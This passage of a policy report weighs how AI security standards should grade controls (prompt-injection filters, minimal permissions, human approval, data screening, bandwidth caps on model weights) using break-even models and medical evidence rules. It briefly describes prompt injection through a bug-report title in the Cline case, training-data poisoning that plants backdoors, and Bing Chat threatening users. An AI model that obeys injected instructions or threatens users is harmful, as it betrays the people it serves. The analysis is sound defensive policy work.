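*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues for early action but also collects recent statements of the opposite view. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a California AI bill in 2024. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risks, the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) asks for strong evidence about risks before any "highly committal policy".

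The original argument was about laws. Applied to a standard, it has three premises: a SHALL costs every company that conforms, untested controls often fail or soon become outdated, and committees are slow to remove a SHALL. If all three are true, a committee that mandates the wrong control makes many companies pay for it for years without benefit.

The premise about cost is true of almost any control, but the amounts differ enormously. A computer can calculate a hash in seconds, whereas approving every action of a busy agent could take up most of an employee's day. Supporters of early action can reply that a cheap control needs little evidence. That argument works less well for a baseline of 49 requirements than for a single control, because money a small company spends on useless requirements cannot be spent on the useful ones.

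Nasr and colleagues' tests strongly support the premise about failure for controls that have to recognise an attack. The premise is much weaker for controls that remove the opportunity for an attack, such as minimal permissions. The effect of these controls follows from how they work, so proving it should not always require a trial.

Waiting for evidence also has a drawback when attackers will learn to defeat a control. If a filter works for two years and a good study of it takes two years, the committee will have its evidence just as the filter stops working. The filter's short life is also a reason to doubt whether it belongs in a standard that is slow to change.

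A bad requirement can take a long time to remove. Mandatory password expiry lasted for decades, though one example doesn't show how long bad requirements usually last. Adding a requirement can also be slow, as it was with Britain's law on default passwords.

### How the premises fit together

A rough calculation shows when slow removal matters. Suppose a control costs a company C a year and, if it works, prevents losses of H a year. The committee puts the probability that it works at p, and expects conclusive evidence in E years. If it waits and the control proves useful, it needs another A years to make the control mandatory. If it acts now and the control proves useless, it needs R years to withdraw the requirement. Acting now is the better bet if

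p × (H − C) × (E + A) > (1 − p) × C × (E + R)

The left side is the average gain from having a useful control earlier, and the right side is the average waste on a useless one.

A committee might have to choose between requiring a filter now and waiting two years for evidence of whether it works. The filter costs £1,000 a year and has a one-in-four chance of working, in which case it would prevent £5,000 of losses a year. If adding or removing a requirement takes five years once the evidence arrives, requiring the filter now brings a working filter into use seven years sooner but keeps a useless one in use for seven years. The expected gain, after the filter's cost, is £7,000 and the expected waste is £5,250, so the committee should act now. If adding a requirement takes two years and removing one takes eight, the expected gain falls to £4,000 and the expected waste rises to £7,500, so the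 committee should wait.

Slow removal therefore favours waiting only to the extent that removal is slower than adoption. If both take equally long, the times cancel out and the decision depends only on whether p × H is greater than C. The calculation assumes that no company adopts the control voluntarily, that the evidence arrives on the same date whatever the committee does, and that money can compensate for any loss. People who favour early action reject the last two assumptions.

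### The case for acting early

Some harms are irreversible. A company can usually survive a forged invoice, but once a thief has copied a developer's model weights, the developer can't get the copy back. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that nobody can recall weights that developers publish themselves, and that users can remove the safeguards on them more easily.

Those who would rather wait can reply that the severity of a harm doesn't make a control more likely to work. Severity does lower the probability of success that a committee should demand, because a large H can outweigh a small p. But by that reasoning, almost any measure with a slight chance of preventing an enormous loss would qualify, and no company could afford them all. The committee still has to compare the measures, so it needs some idea of how well each one works.

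Evidence may also arrive too late. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. They argue that a good record can lead engineers to ignore warnings. But nine successes were not strong evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer had objected to it because they feared that the cold would affect the rubber seals. Challenger is therefore a better argument for taking engineering analysis seriously than for acting without evidence.

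*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned in the month of his veto, takes much the same position. It counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which people can reliably predict would do extensive harm without having to see one explode.

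Their main historical argument for early action concerns the internet, which its designers built for a small community who trusted one another. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer crimes from a single year and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, got out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the network became commercial, a change would have needed agreement from many more parties.

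This shows that a missing requirement can be as hard to correct as a mistaken one. But such cases are easier to find in hindsight, when everyone knows which warnings came true. Password expiry was also an early choice that became entrenched, and it was wrong. The California report cautions that history never repeats precisely.

Developers may also have evidence they don't share. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues criticise the company for never publishing a report on the cause. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the document in court. The California report describes how tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for publicity that cast doubt on it.

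The tobacco companies, however, were hiding evidence of danger, and the remedy was never in doubt, since not smoking avoids most of the risk. A developer's unpublished data might show that an attack is common, but they might equally show that the usual control against it fails. Secrecy is a good reason to make developers disclose what they know, but not by itself a reason to make everyone install a particular control.

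### Requirements that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues largely accept that conclusion. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They argue that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because process rules help produce the missing evidence.

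Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and documentation of security measures. In February 2025 they found nine of the 15 fully in place in the EU but only one in the UK, a national institute for AI governance. Some object that the goals would burden developers. Casper and colleagues argue that documentation is a much smaller burden than a ban and that large developers have already promised to do much of it. Others worry that the information would lead to stricter rules later. The reply is that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

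Both replies suit large AI developers better than a ten-person company with an email assistant, which may have promised nothing and has nobody to write the reports. The distinction between substance and process also sorts security controls poorly. A prompt-injection filter would count as process because it affects how a company runs its assistant, yet requiring one produces no evidence unless the company reports what the filter caught and missed. A standards committee would do better to ask whether a requirement gives other people information they would not otherwise have. A requirement to report successful attacks does this. Logs that never leave the company may help its own investigators, but they give the committee no information.

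The two sides disagree about less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues call the 2024 article's proposals "unworkably vague" and object that the article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Undisclosed interests are a reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that the article called for incident reporting and monitoring. In 2025 Bommasani and many of the same co-authors argued in *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. The California report recommends the same, and both Bommasani and Casper belonged to the writing group of Bengio's 2026 report.

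Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge it. Mandatory reporting might help, because without it a committee that waits for evidence may wait indefinitely.

### Five exceptions in medicine

According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, GRADE normally allows only conditional advice on weak evidence because a panel that is unsure about a treatment's benefits and harms can hardly be confident that the benefits are greater. But GRADE recognises five situations in which a panel may give strong advice on weak evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes them as cases where the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved the advice wrong. The medical examples below are MAGICapp's.

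| Situation | Medical example | Strong advice | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation, possible benefit | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, based on studies of seasonal influenza | For | Isolating a model whose theft could do irreversible harm |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Azathioprine with prednisone for a disease that scars the lungs | Against | Human approval of every tool call, which certainly costs time |
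| Benefits apparently similar, one option clearly less harmful or costly | Treating a bacterial infection, instead of radiotherapy or surgery, for an early lymphoma | For the less harmful or cheaper option | A short warning email instead of a phishing course |
| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly more harmful | Certain newer blood thinners during pregnancy | Against the riskier option | Model files in a format that can carry hidden code (a danger that is already well established) |
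| Possible catastrophic harm from the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against | Giving an agent unlimited control over payments |

All five situations have some counterpart in AI security, but only the life-threatening one justifies adding a measure because it might help. The comparison of similar options favours the less harmful or cheaper one, and the remaining three situations lead to advice against something. A committee worried about catastrophic harm could use that reasoning to prohibit a dangerous arrangement, such as unlimited payments, but not to require an unproven filter.

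Even in a life-threatening situation, an unproven measure should meet certain conditions before it is recommended. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended oseltamivir because avian influenza killed many of its victims and no effective alternative existed. The side effects and the cost also had to be acceptable. A prompt-injection filter for the email assistant doesn't meet these conditions, because the company has a better alternative, which is to limit the payments the assistant can make.

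A SHALL is also stricter than a strong medical recommendation, because a doctor can depart from the recommendation for an unusual patient. If anything, a committee should therefore use the exceptions more sparingly than a medical panel does.

World Health Organization (WHO) panels have often made strong recommendations on weak evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE. Of the 289 strong recommendations in those guidelines, 160 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016), Alexander, Brito and colleagues reviewed 160 such recommendations and found that only 25 fitted one of the five situations in which GRADE accepts a strong recommendation on weak evidence. They judged that 73 should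 have been conditional. In another 33 the panel had underrated good evidence, and the remaining 29 were statements of good practice.

Interviews with panel members, reported in *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), suggest why panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Some members saw little value in conditional advice or feared that people would ignore it. Others mentioned political considerations or were sure of a benefit even though they had rated the evidence as weak.

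The fear of being ignored was reasonable. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that countries adopt the WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. The paper's own study of Irish national guidelines found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations rested on weak evidence or no studies, and none of the guidelines named the exception it relied on. A committee working under ETSI's rules is also tempted to use stronger wording, because companies can ignore a SHOULD without giving a reason. But if the committee uses SHALL whenever it wants attention, readers can no longer tell which requirements have good evidence behind them.

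### A requirement for an unsolved problem

The strongest candidates for early action are controls that protect very dangerous models and take years to build. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that researchers at RAND defined for protecting AI model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out draft requirements for this level and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

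SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the project aims to enable US developers to reach Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. The document is version 0.1 of a non-profit group's proposal, written as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. It calls itself a standard, but no recognised standards body has approved it.

One set of controls covers data from outside the organisation, such as web pages collected for training. It has to receive all such data in a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Software then screens the data for poisoning and other attacks, and only data that passes may go further. People review what the software flags, or a sample of it.

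The draft states that detection systems "must resist adversarial bypass attacks". In the next sentence, Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem and concede that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. An organisation therefore cannot fully meet this requirement against the attackers the draft is about. The draft also lists how to test or certify such a detector as an open question.

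Because detection is unreliable, the draft also requires isolation and investment in research. Isolation keeps unscreened data out, but it doesn't make up for a weak detector, because a poisoned document that passes screening enters with the rest of the data. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 such documents to plant a backdoor. The draft sets no minimum for research spending, so a very small sum might meet the requirement.

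Thiergart and colleagues have a better defence, which is that some measures take a long time to build. They limited this first version to measures that organisations have to plan years in advance, such as secure buildings and special chips. A separate staging area fits that description because it affects the layout of a building and its network. A detector is mostly software, which an organisation can install or replace later. Lead time is a good argument for requiring the staging area now, but a weak one for requiring a detector that doesn't yet work well enough.

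The draft also has organisations keep samples of the attacks they detect and record which version of the detector screened which data. When a better detector appears, they can screen the old data again. These records would be useful even if every current detector turned out to be poor.

### A limit whose effect can be calculated

The draft's bandwidth limit is quite different. A developer would keep its most sensitive weights in an isolated network, called a weight enclave, with hardware that caps the speed at which data can leave. The cap is meant to hold even if nobody notices the attack. Stealing a model of S bytes through a connection of B bits per second takes at least

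t = 8S / B seconds

A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, occupies one terabyte. Copying it out over a connection of one megabit per second would take 93 days, even if the attacker used the full capacity. An attacker who used only a tenth of the capacity to stay hidden would need about two and a half years.

The calculation is useful only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each produce 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token. Together they need 16 megabits per second, and at that speed the whole model could leave in less than six days. The draft suggests ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing the models' intermediate reasoning before sending the results. It doesn't set the cap, which each organisation has to calculate from the size of its model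 and the threats it expects.

The cap also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk or using a model's outputs to train an imitation. If several enclaves held the same model, an attacker could copy a different part from each.

Even so, the committee could estimate what the limit does without a trial. It would need to know how much of a burden the limit imposes, which could be heavy because larger transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model at several locations. Opponents of a mandatory limit can still argue that it is too burdensome or that such an attack is unlikely, but they can't reasonably object that nobody knows whether it works.

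### Where the two sides part

Data screening divides the two sides much more sharply than the bandwidth limit does, because it probably stops clumsy attackers but not skilled ones. Supporters of early action value the attacks it stops and the samples it collects. Those who prefer to wait object that it is expensive and may persuade managers the problem is solved. Data on how many poisoning attempts are clumsy would help settle the disagreement.

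The two sides also disagree about what will happen if a committee leaves a control optional. One side expects researchers to keep testing it and companies to adopt whatever proves useful. The other expects developers to withhold unflattering results and companies to ignore the advice, as most manufacturers of consumer devices ignored the British code. The outcome may depend on the control, since a company has more reason to adopt one that protects its own bank account than one that requires it to report an embarrassing attack.

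More evidence would not settle who should bear the burden of proof. Some would require a standards committee to show that a control works before making companies pay for it, while others would require a company to show that a dangerous system is safe without the control before running it. Taken literally, the second demand is impossible to meet because, as Herley argued, nobody can observe that a system is secure. It is also excessive for an email assistant, whose owner bears most of the losses and so has good reason to choose sensible controls. It is more justified for a model whose theft could injure millions of people, because the developer would pay for the security but others would suffer most of the harm.

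## Criteria for choosing a level, applied to six controls

Drafters who disagree about the burden of proof can still ask the same seven questions about a control:

1. How severe is the harm, and does some of it fall on people who don't pay for the control?
2. How much does the control reduce the harm once attackers have adapted to it?
3. How certain is that estimate?
4. What does the control cost, including staff time and the legitimate work it holds up?
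5. Do circumstances vary so much that some companies would be right to decline it?
6. Can competent assessors agree on whether a company has it?
7. Would a requirement keep companies from using a better method?

Severity, reduction, certainty and cost determine whether a control is worth having. The other criteria matter more for whether to require it of everyone. A control can be well worth its cost for most companies and still be a poor choice for a SHALL, because a few companies would lose far more than they gained or because nobody could check compliance. Harm to others matters to both decisions, because preventing it makes the control more valuable to society and because the company paying for the control has too little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

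### Published criteria

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes some of the clearest criteria in its *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), a voluntary list of basic practices for organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as utilities and hospitals. A practice qualifies if it has demonstrated value against common threats, is clear and easy to define, and is simple and cheap enough for small and medium-sized organisations. These criteria support the questions about reduction, verifiability and cost.

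An effective control can still fail the criteria. CISA left out "zero trust", an approach in which systems check every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. CISA calls it very effective but expects many small organisations to struggle with it.

CISA's earlier criteria, listed in the FAQ on its *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, required a practice to "significantly and directly reduce" risk. The 2025 criteria require demonstrated value but no longer require a large or direct effect, and they don't specify what counts as a demonstration.

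CISA also rates the cost of each goal as low if it takes less than 5% of an organisation's annual security budget and high if it takes more than 15%. The cost of a £1,000 filter is low for a company that spends £100,000 a year on security and high for one that spends £5,000. The total burden of the requirements matters too. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, sorts the requirements in its verification standard for applications into three levels. Version 5 rebalanced the levels to make it easier to get started, according to slides by Yardeni (2026).

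Several fields support the question about circumstances. The NCSC chose three rules for consumer devices partly because they suited every device in scope. In medicine, *The Canadian Society of Nephrology methods in developing and adapting clinical practice* explains that only a small proportion of people would not want a strongly recommended treatment, whereas many would not want a weakly recommended one. *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* adds that a strong recommendation should apply to almost all patients, so a doctor doesn't need to review the evidence carefully with each one. A committee could apply the same test to a SHALL by asking whether nearly every well-informed company would choose the control.

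The right level for a control can change over time. Under US rules for health data, encryption is "addressable", so an organisation must assess whether it is reasonable and appropriate. An organisation that decides against it must document why and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable. The US health department's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed making encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions. The department argued that most software now includes encryption and that affordable products exist for the rest. Encryption had become cheaper and easier, so few organisations still had a good reason to decline it.

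The US Department of Defense's guide to the cybersecurity of AI systems (DoD, 2025) leaves more to individual judgement. It lets the people responsible for a system select the controls that are "appropriate and feasible". They record any deviation from the baseline in a security plan, which a senior official considers when deciding whether the system may operate. A company following a voluntary standard usually has no such official to review its reasons for deviating.

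Bradner's rule against imposing a particular method supports the question about better methods. So do the criteria that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) uses to assign levels to its rules for making websites accessible to disabled people. According to the criteria, which Wolberger quoted in a message to a W3C mailing list, the working group considers whether a rule is essential, whether all relevant content can meet it, and whether people could learn the necessary skill within a week. It also considers whether the rule restricts a page's appearance or function, and whether users have a workaround if a page breaks the rule. Wolberger pointed out that W3C provides no way to convert these answers into a level. The seven questions above have the same limitation, so two committees could agree on every answer and still choose different levels.

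None of these lists includes the question of whether a control still works after attackers adapt to it. This report adds that question because of Nasr and colleagues' tests of injection defences. The question about certainty comes mainly from GRADE, a medical system for grading evidence, rather than from security standards.

Governments consider harm to others mainly to justify having a law at all. DCMS argued that neither the makers nor the owners of insecure devices pay the full cost of attacks that use them. A hijacked camera may keep working normally while it helps overwhelm someone else's website, so its owner has little reason to notice or to pay for a safer one.

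### A break-even model

Executive Order 12866 directed US agencies to regulate only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justified the costs. It also stated that some of these benefits and costs are hard to quantify. *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, quotes the order and explains how to compare benefits and costs.

A much simpler comparison is enough to show how the questions about a security control fit together. The model below is illustrative, and the figures are invented. A control is worth its cost if

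e × a × L > c

where e is the proportion by which the control reduces the risk, a is the yearly chance of an attack, L is the loss from the attack and c is the yearly cost of the control.

Suppose a is 5%, L is £2 million and c is £20,000. Without the control, the company would lose an average of £100,000 a year, so the control breaks even if it reduces the risk by 20%. If the committee is confident that the true reduction is about 50%, it doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the reduction could be anywhere between 5% and 50%, better evidence might change the decision.

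Costs can differ greatly between companies. Suppose one company in ten would have to pay £300,000 a year, perhaps to replace an old payment system that can't enforce limits. The average cost is then £48,000, and a SHALL that applies to every company breaks even only if the control reduces risk by 48%. If the committee exempts the high-cost companies, the others need a reduction of only 20%. The exemption is sensible because even a perfect control would save each exempt company only £100,000 a year.

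The following table shows the total yearly gain for a group of ten such companies, after the cost of the control.

| Choice of level | If the control reduces risk by 30% | If the control reduces risk by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| SHALL for all ten | Loss of £180,000 | Gain of £120,000 |
| SHALL with an exemption for the expensive case | Gain of £90,000 | Gain of £360,000 |
| SHOULD, if four or five of the other nine adopt it (an average of 4.5) | Gain of £45,000 | Gain of £180,000 |

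The exemption gives the best result if the committee can describe in advance which companies qualify. If it can't, a SHOULD lets each company decide using what it knows about its own costs. A control can therefore be worthwhile for nine companies in ten and still warrant only a SHOULD.

A SHOULD is useful only if companies follow it. With a 60% reduction, it produces a better result than a uniform SHALL if more than a third of the nine companies adopt the control. When DCMS considered a voluntary security label for consumer devices, it assumed that only the 1.8% of manufacturers that had publicly committed to the rules would use it. It estimated that the label would have a net benefit of £3.7 million over ten years, compared with £6.8 billion for the law. Both estimates assumed the same halving of the risk, so most of the difference came from how many products were expected to comply.

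### When other people bear the loss

In June 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which analyses blood and other samples for hospitals in London. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), an impact assessment for new security legislation, puts the company's loss at £32.7 million, compared with a profit of £4.3 million the year before. Hospitals also postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. Synnovis had a strong financial reason to prevent such an attack, but its loss did not include the harm to those patients.

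Suppose an attack in the model costs the company £2 million and other people another £3 million. The control costs the company £20,000 a year. It breaks even for society if it reduces the risk by 8%, but the company needs a 20% reduction to break even. If the real reduction is 12%, the control saves the company only £12,000 a year, so the company would sensibly ignore a SHOULD. The control saves society as a whole £30,000 a year, so the committee has a good reason to use SHALL.

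Unequal costs still matter when harm to others is counted. The company facing a £300,000 bill would prevent at most £250,000 of expected losses a year, including other people's losses, so it should be exempt unless an attack on it would do more harm than an attack on any of the other nine.

British law treats small firms in a similar way. The existing regulations on essential services exempt small and very small firms. But the Bill would let regulators bring such a firm into scope if it were a critical supplier, because an attack on it could disrupt services that many people rely on.

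### Limits of the model

Nobody knows the yearly chance of attack for an email assistant. If it is 1% instead of 5%, the £20,000 control has to prevent every attack to break even, while at 10% it only has to prevent a tenth of them. Losses are only slightly better understood. KPMG, quoted by DSIT, estimated the average cost of a significant attack on a British business at £194,729, about a tenth of the figure in the example. At that loss and a 5% chance of attack, even a perfect control would not be worth £20,000 a year.

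DSIT had the same problem with the Bill, acknowledging that it couldn't estimate how many attacks the new rules would prevent. It estimated that the rules would cost IT service providers and data centres about £120 million a year, and that an attack on a large firm in the sector cost about £1.1 million. The rules would therefore break even if they prevented 109 attacks a year, or roughly one for every eight of the 852 or so firms in this group.

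DSIT obtained its range of 91 to 136 attacks only by varying the cost of an attack by 20% in each direction. It also compared the cost of the rules with £943 million, the total loss if every newly regulated firm suffered one attack. The rules could save that much in a year only if attackers would otherwise hit every firm and the rules stopped them all. The break-even figure of 109 avoided attacks is more useful because critics and supporters can use it to identify what they disagree about. It leaves out harm to the public, so the rules could be worthwhile even if they prevented fewer attacks.

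Some supporters of break-even analysis think comparisons can help when a benefit has no price. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a critical law review article, describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's suggestion that the value US agencies put on preventing a death, then about $9 million, could serve as an upper limit for harms short of death. This works for an injury to one person, but it gives no upper limit for the theft of a model that could harm millions.

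The model also doesn't distinguish rare, very large losses from smaller, more frequent ones with the same average. A 5% yearly chance of losing £2 million and a 0.1% yearly chance of losing £100 million both give an average loss of £100,000 a year. Many companies could survive the smaller loss, but the larger one might bankrupt them and leave customers and creditors to bear the rest. Companies would also find it hard to learn from experience, because a 0.1% yearly risk among 100 companies produces about one such loss every ten years.

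Sunstein (2024) similarly notes that the costs and benefits of financial rules are exceptionally hard to specify when the rules are meant to prevent another financial meltdown. He also discusses a rule on rear visibility in cars, where the standard value of a life leaves out the lifelong anguish of parents who accidentally kill their own child while reversing. Some losses from security failures, such as the publication of patients' medical records, are also hard to price.

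The model also assumes that an attack prevented at one company doesn't happen somewhere else. If thieves move to a less protected neighbour instead, the company still benefits, but society benefits much less. This weakens the case for recommending a control that only some companies will adopt. A SHALL may still be justified, because thieves have fewer easy targets when every company within reach has the control.

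### Levels for the six controls

These grades apply to the company whose assistant reads mail from strangers and can make payments. They would be different for an assistant that only sorts mail into folders.

| Control | Level | Deciding criterion | Finding that would change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes for model files | SHALL, for the developer | Very low cost for a near-certain benefit | Download software checks signatures automatically, so a separate hash adds nothing (MAY) |
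| Minimal permissions | SHALL, for the company | The limit holds after attackers adapt | The limits block so much normal work that most companies switch them off (SHOULD) |
| Prompt-injection filter | SHOULD, for the company | Little protection against attackers who adapt | Skilled attackers who know the filter repeatedly fail to beat it (SHALL), or it adds nothing to a resistant model (MAY) |
| Human approval before consequential actions | SHALL for payments to new accounts; SHOULD for other consequential actions | Cost, which depends on the number of approvals | Employees approve nearly all forged payments in a realistic trial (SHOULD for payments too) |
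| Records of training-data sources | SHALL, for the developer | The loss falls mainly on customers | Developers with good records still can't tell which models a poisoned source has affected (SHOULD) |
| AI security training for staff | SHOULD for people who set up the assistant; MAY for everyone else | High cost of training everyone for a small or unknown benefit | In a trial, trained staff set up assistants that are measurably harder to attack (SHALL for them) |

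**Published hashes.** Publishing hashes costs so little that the uncertainty about attacks hardly matters. If it takes £100 of staff time a year and a tampered model would cost its users £2 million, it pays for itself even if it prevents only one such loss in 20,000 years. Developers should also be able to meet the requirement with digital signatures, which are the stronger method. If someone found a way to forge SHA-256 hashes, the committee would need to change the algorithm but not the level.

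**Minimal permissions.** A payment limit enforced outside the model holds however an attacker words an email. Companies' circumstances vary less than they seem to, because a company whose assistant can't make payments already meets the limit. CISA added the enforcement of minimal permissions to its list in 2025. Verification is the weak point, because two assessors may disagree about whether permissions are "minimal". They can agree on whether the payment system rejects an order above £500, so a SHALL is justified for specific limits of that kind. The burden on users also needs monitoring, since many Claude Code users have loosened their own limits.

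**Prompt-injection filters.** The value of a filter depends on the company's other controls. The model assumes a 5% chance of attack and a £2 million loss if nothing limits the assistant's payments. In that case, a £1,000 filter is worth buying even if it reduces the risk by only 1%. If the company caps payments at £5,000 a day and would notice a fraud within ten days, it can lose at most £50,000, and the same filter has to reduce the risk by 40% to be worth buying. A committee that grades each control as if the company had no others will therefore require too many.

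Payment limits don't stop the assistant from leaking confidential mail, so a filter may still be useful against unsophisticated attackers, which is enough to justify a SHOULD. The latest models resist most injected instructions without a separate filter, which is an argument for MAY. But the company in this example downloaded its own model, which may be older or less resistant, and it may not have the safeguards that large developers run alongside theirs.

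**Records of training data.** Suppose keeping these records costs a developer £20,000 a year. If a website used for training turns out to be poisoned, a developer without records can't tell which models learned from it, and 1,000 customers each lose £500 while their assistants are out of use. If the chance of this is 5% a year, the average loss is £25,000 a year, so the records break even if they prevent the loss for 80% of the customers. The developer loses very little in this example, so it has no financial reason to keep them.

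The certainty of the practical benefit is very low, so some drafters would choose SHOULD. The argument for SHALL is that a developer can easily record a source when it collects the data but may be unable to reconstruct the record years later. The requirement should cover only data that the developer collected itself, because a company that adapts somebody else's model can't document data it has never seen.

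**Staff training.** An hour of training a year for 1,000 employees costs £30,000 at £30 an hour. In the model, it would have to reduce the risk by 30% to break even. Nobody has shown that AI security training does this, and the San Diego phishing trial is discouraging. An eight-hour course for the three people who set up the assistant costs £720 and would break even with a reduction of less than 1%. These people also decide what the assistant may do, so they have more opportunity to use what they learn.

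ETSI made such training mandatory, but an assessor can easily check only who attended. Another reason to choose SHOULD over SHALL is that a company buying an assistant already configured by its supplier may have nobody who needs the longer course.

### Why drafters may disagree about human approval

A general rule that people must approve the assistant's actions could require three approvals a day or 500. Checking three payments a day for two minutes each, at £30 an hour, costs £750 over 250 working days a year. If an unapproved payment could cost £2 million and the yearly chance of an attack is 5%, the expected yearly loss is £100,000, so the checks break even if they reduce the risk by 0.75%. Approving 500 tool calls a day at ten seconds each costs about £10,400 a year and must reduce the risk by just over 10% to break even. Anthropic's experiment concerned programming, but the fatigue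 it found gives little reason to expect an employee who approves hundreds of routine calls a day to catch many dangerous ones.

A drafter who wants a SHALL for employee approval of payments to new accounts can point to the low cost, the size of the possible loss and the example of Choice Escrow, which had declined a second approval for its transfers. An assessor can easily verify the requirement by telling the assistant to pay a new account and checking whether the payment is held for an employee. If there is a list of approved suppliers, somebody also needs to decide who goes on it, or an attacker who controls the assistant might add an account.

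Another drafter could accept all this and still prefer SHOULD. An employee who sees a convincing invoice may approve it without checking the account number, and managers who trust the approval step may raise the payment limits. A company might do better by calling the supplier on a number it already has, or by using a bank service that checks whether the account number matches the supplier's name. If the standard requires an approval click, the company may decide that the click is enough and do neither.

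The disagreement is partly about how employees behave, which researchers could test by sending forged invoices to the finance staff of several companies, with their employers' consent, and counting how many payments the staff approve. They would also need to check whether companies with an approval step relax their other controls. If staff stopped even a modest share of the forgeries and companies kept their other controls, the case for SHALL would be strong.

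On present evidence, SHALL is the better choice for new accounts because approvals are few and the payments are hard to recover. A drafter more worried about careless approval, or about companies that pay suppliers overnight with nobody on duty, could reasonably choose SHOULD. The evidence would not settle how much freedom to leave companies that have a better method.

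## Ways to write a requirement when evidence is thin

A committee that doubts a control has options besides a plain SHALL or SHOULD. It can require the control only where the case for it is strongest, let companies depart from it on stated terms, make them collect the missing evidence, or warn readers that the requirement level will probably change. Existing standards do all of these, with mixed results.

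### Conditions and tiers

A conditional requirement applies only when a stated fact is true, so companies that would gain little from the control don't have to pay for it. For example, nobody knows how well screening training data prevents poisoning, but it is most likely to help where strangers can alter the data. A drafter could therefore write, "A Developer that trains a model on web pages that anyone can edit shall screen those pages for data poisoning."

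A condition can leave out a dangerous case if drafters describe only the cases they have in mind. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post, reports that the researcher Adnan Khan showed how an attacker could compromise the official releases of Cline, an AI coding tool. The attacker only had to file a public report about the software with an instruction in its title, which an AI model then followed. A requirement for systems that read "emails and documents from outsiders" might not have covered that title, but one for systems that read "any text that an outsider can write" would have.

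Companies can also rearrange their business to escape a condition. For example, a developer that buys copies of web pages from a data broker could argue that the condition doesn't apply because nobody can edit the copies.

A tiered standard attaches requirements to levels of assurance. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, with each requirement assigned to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, such as the email assistant. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems that need protection from sophisticated attacks. The latest stable version is 1.0, and OWASP is working on 1.01.

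Tiers can spare small users the most expensive controls, but they don't make up for weak evidence. Large organisations can best afford to experiment with an unproven filter, which could be a reason to put it at the top level, but they also face the most skilled attackers, against whom filters do worst.

OWASP lets each organisation choose its own target level, so a careless organisation can settle for Level 1. A customer can prevent this by naming the level in the contract.

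According to OWASP's *Preface*, the standard excludes aspirational guidance and includes only requirements that someone can check objectively. But a checkable requirement can still be weak. For example, requirement C9.4.3 has assessors verify that the credentials agents use to identify themselves "rotate on a defined schedule", so rotating them once every ten years would pass.

OWASP also keeps a research wiki that covers the gaps in each requirement, including the maturity of available tools and open research questions. Other standards bodies could do the same with little effort. Readers would then no longer have to guess from a control's level how confident the drafters were in it.

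### Adopt the control or explain why not

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage their use of AI. Its Annex A lists 38 controls. An organisation works out which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with the annex to check for omissions. It must then list the controls it needs in a Statement of Applicability and justify each inclusion and exclusion. ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, requires a similar document.

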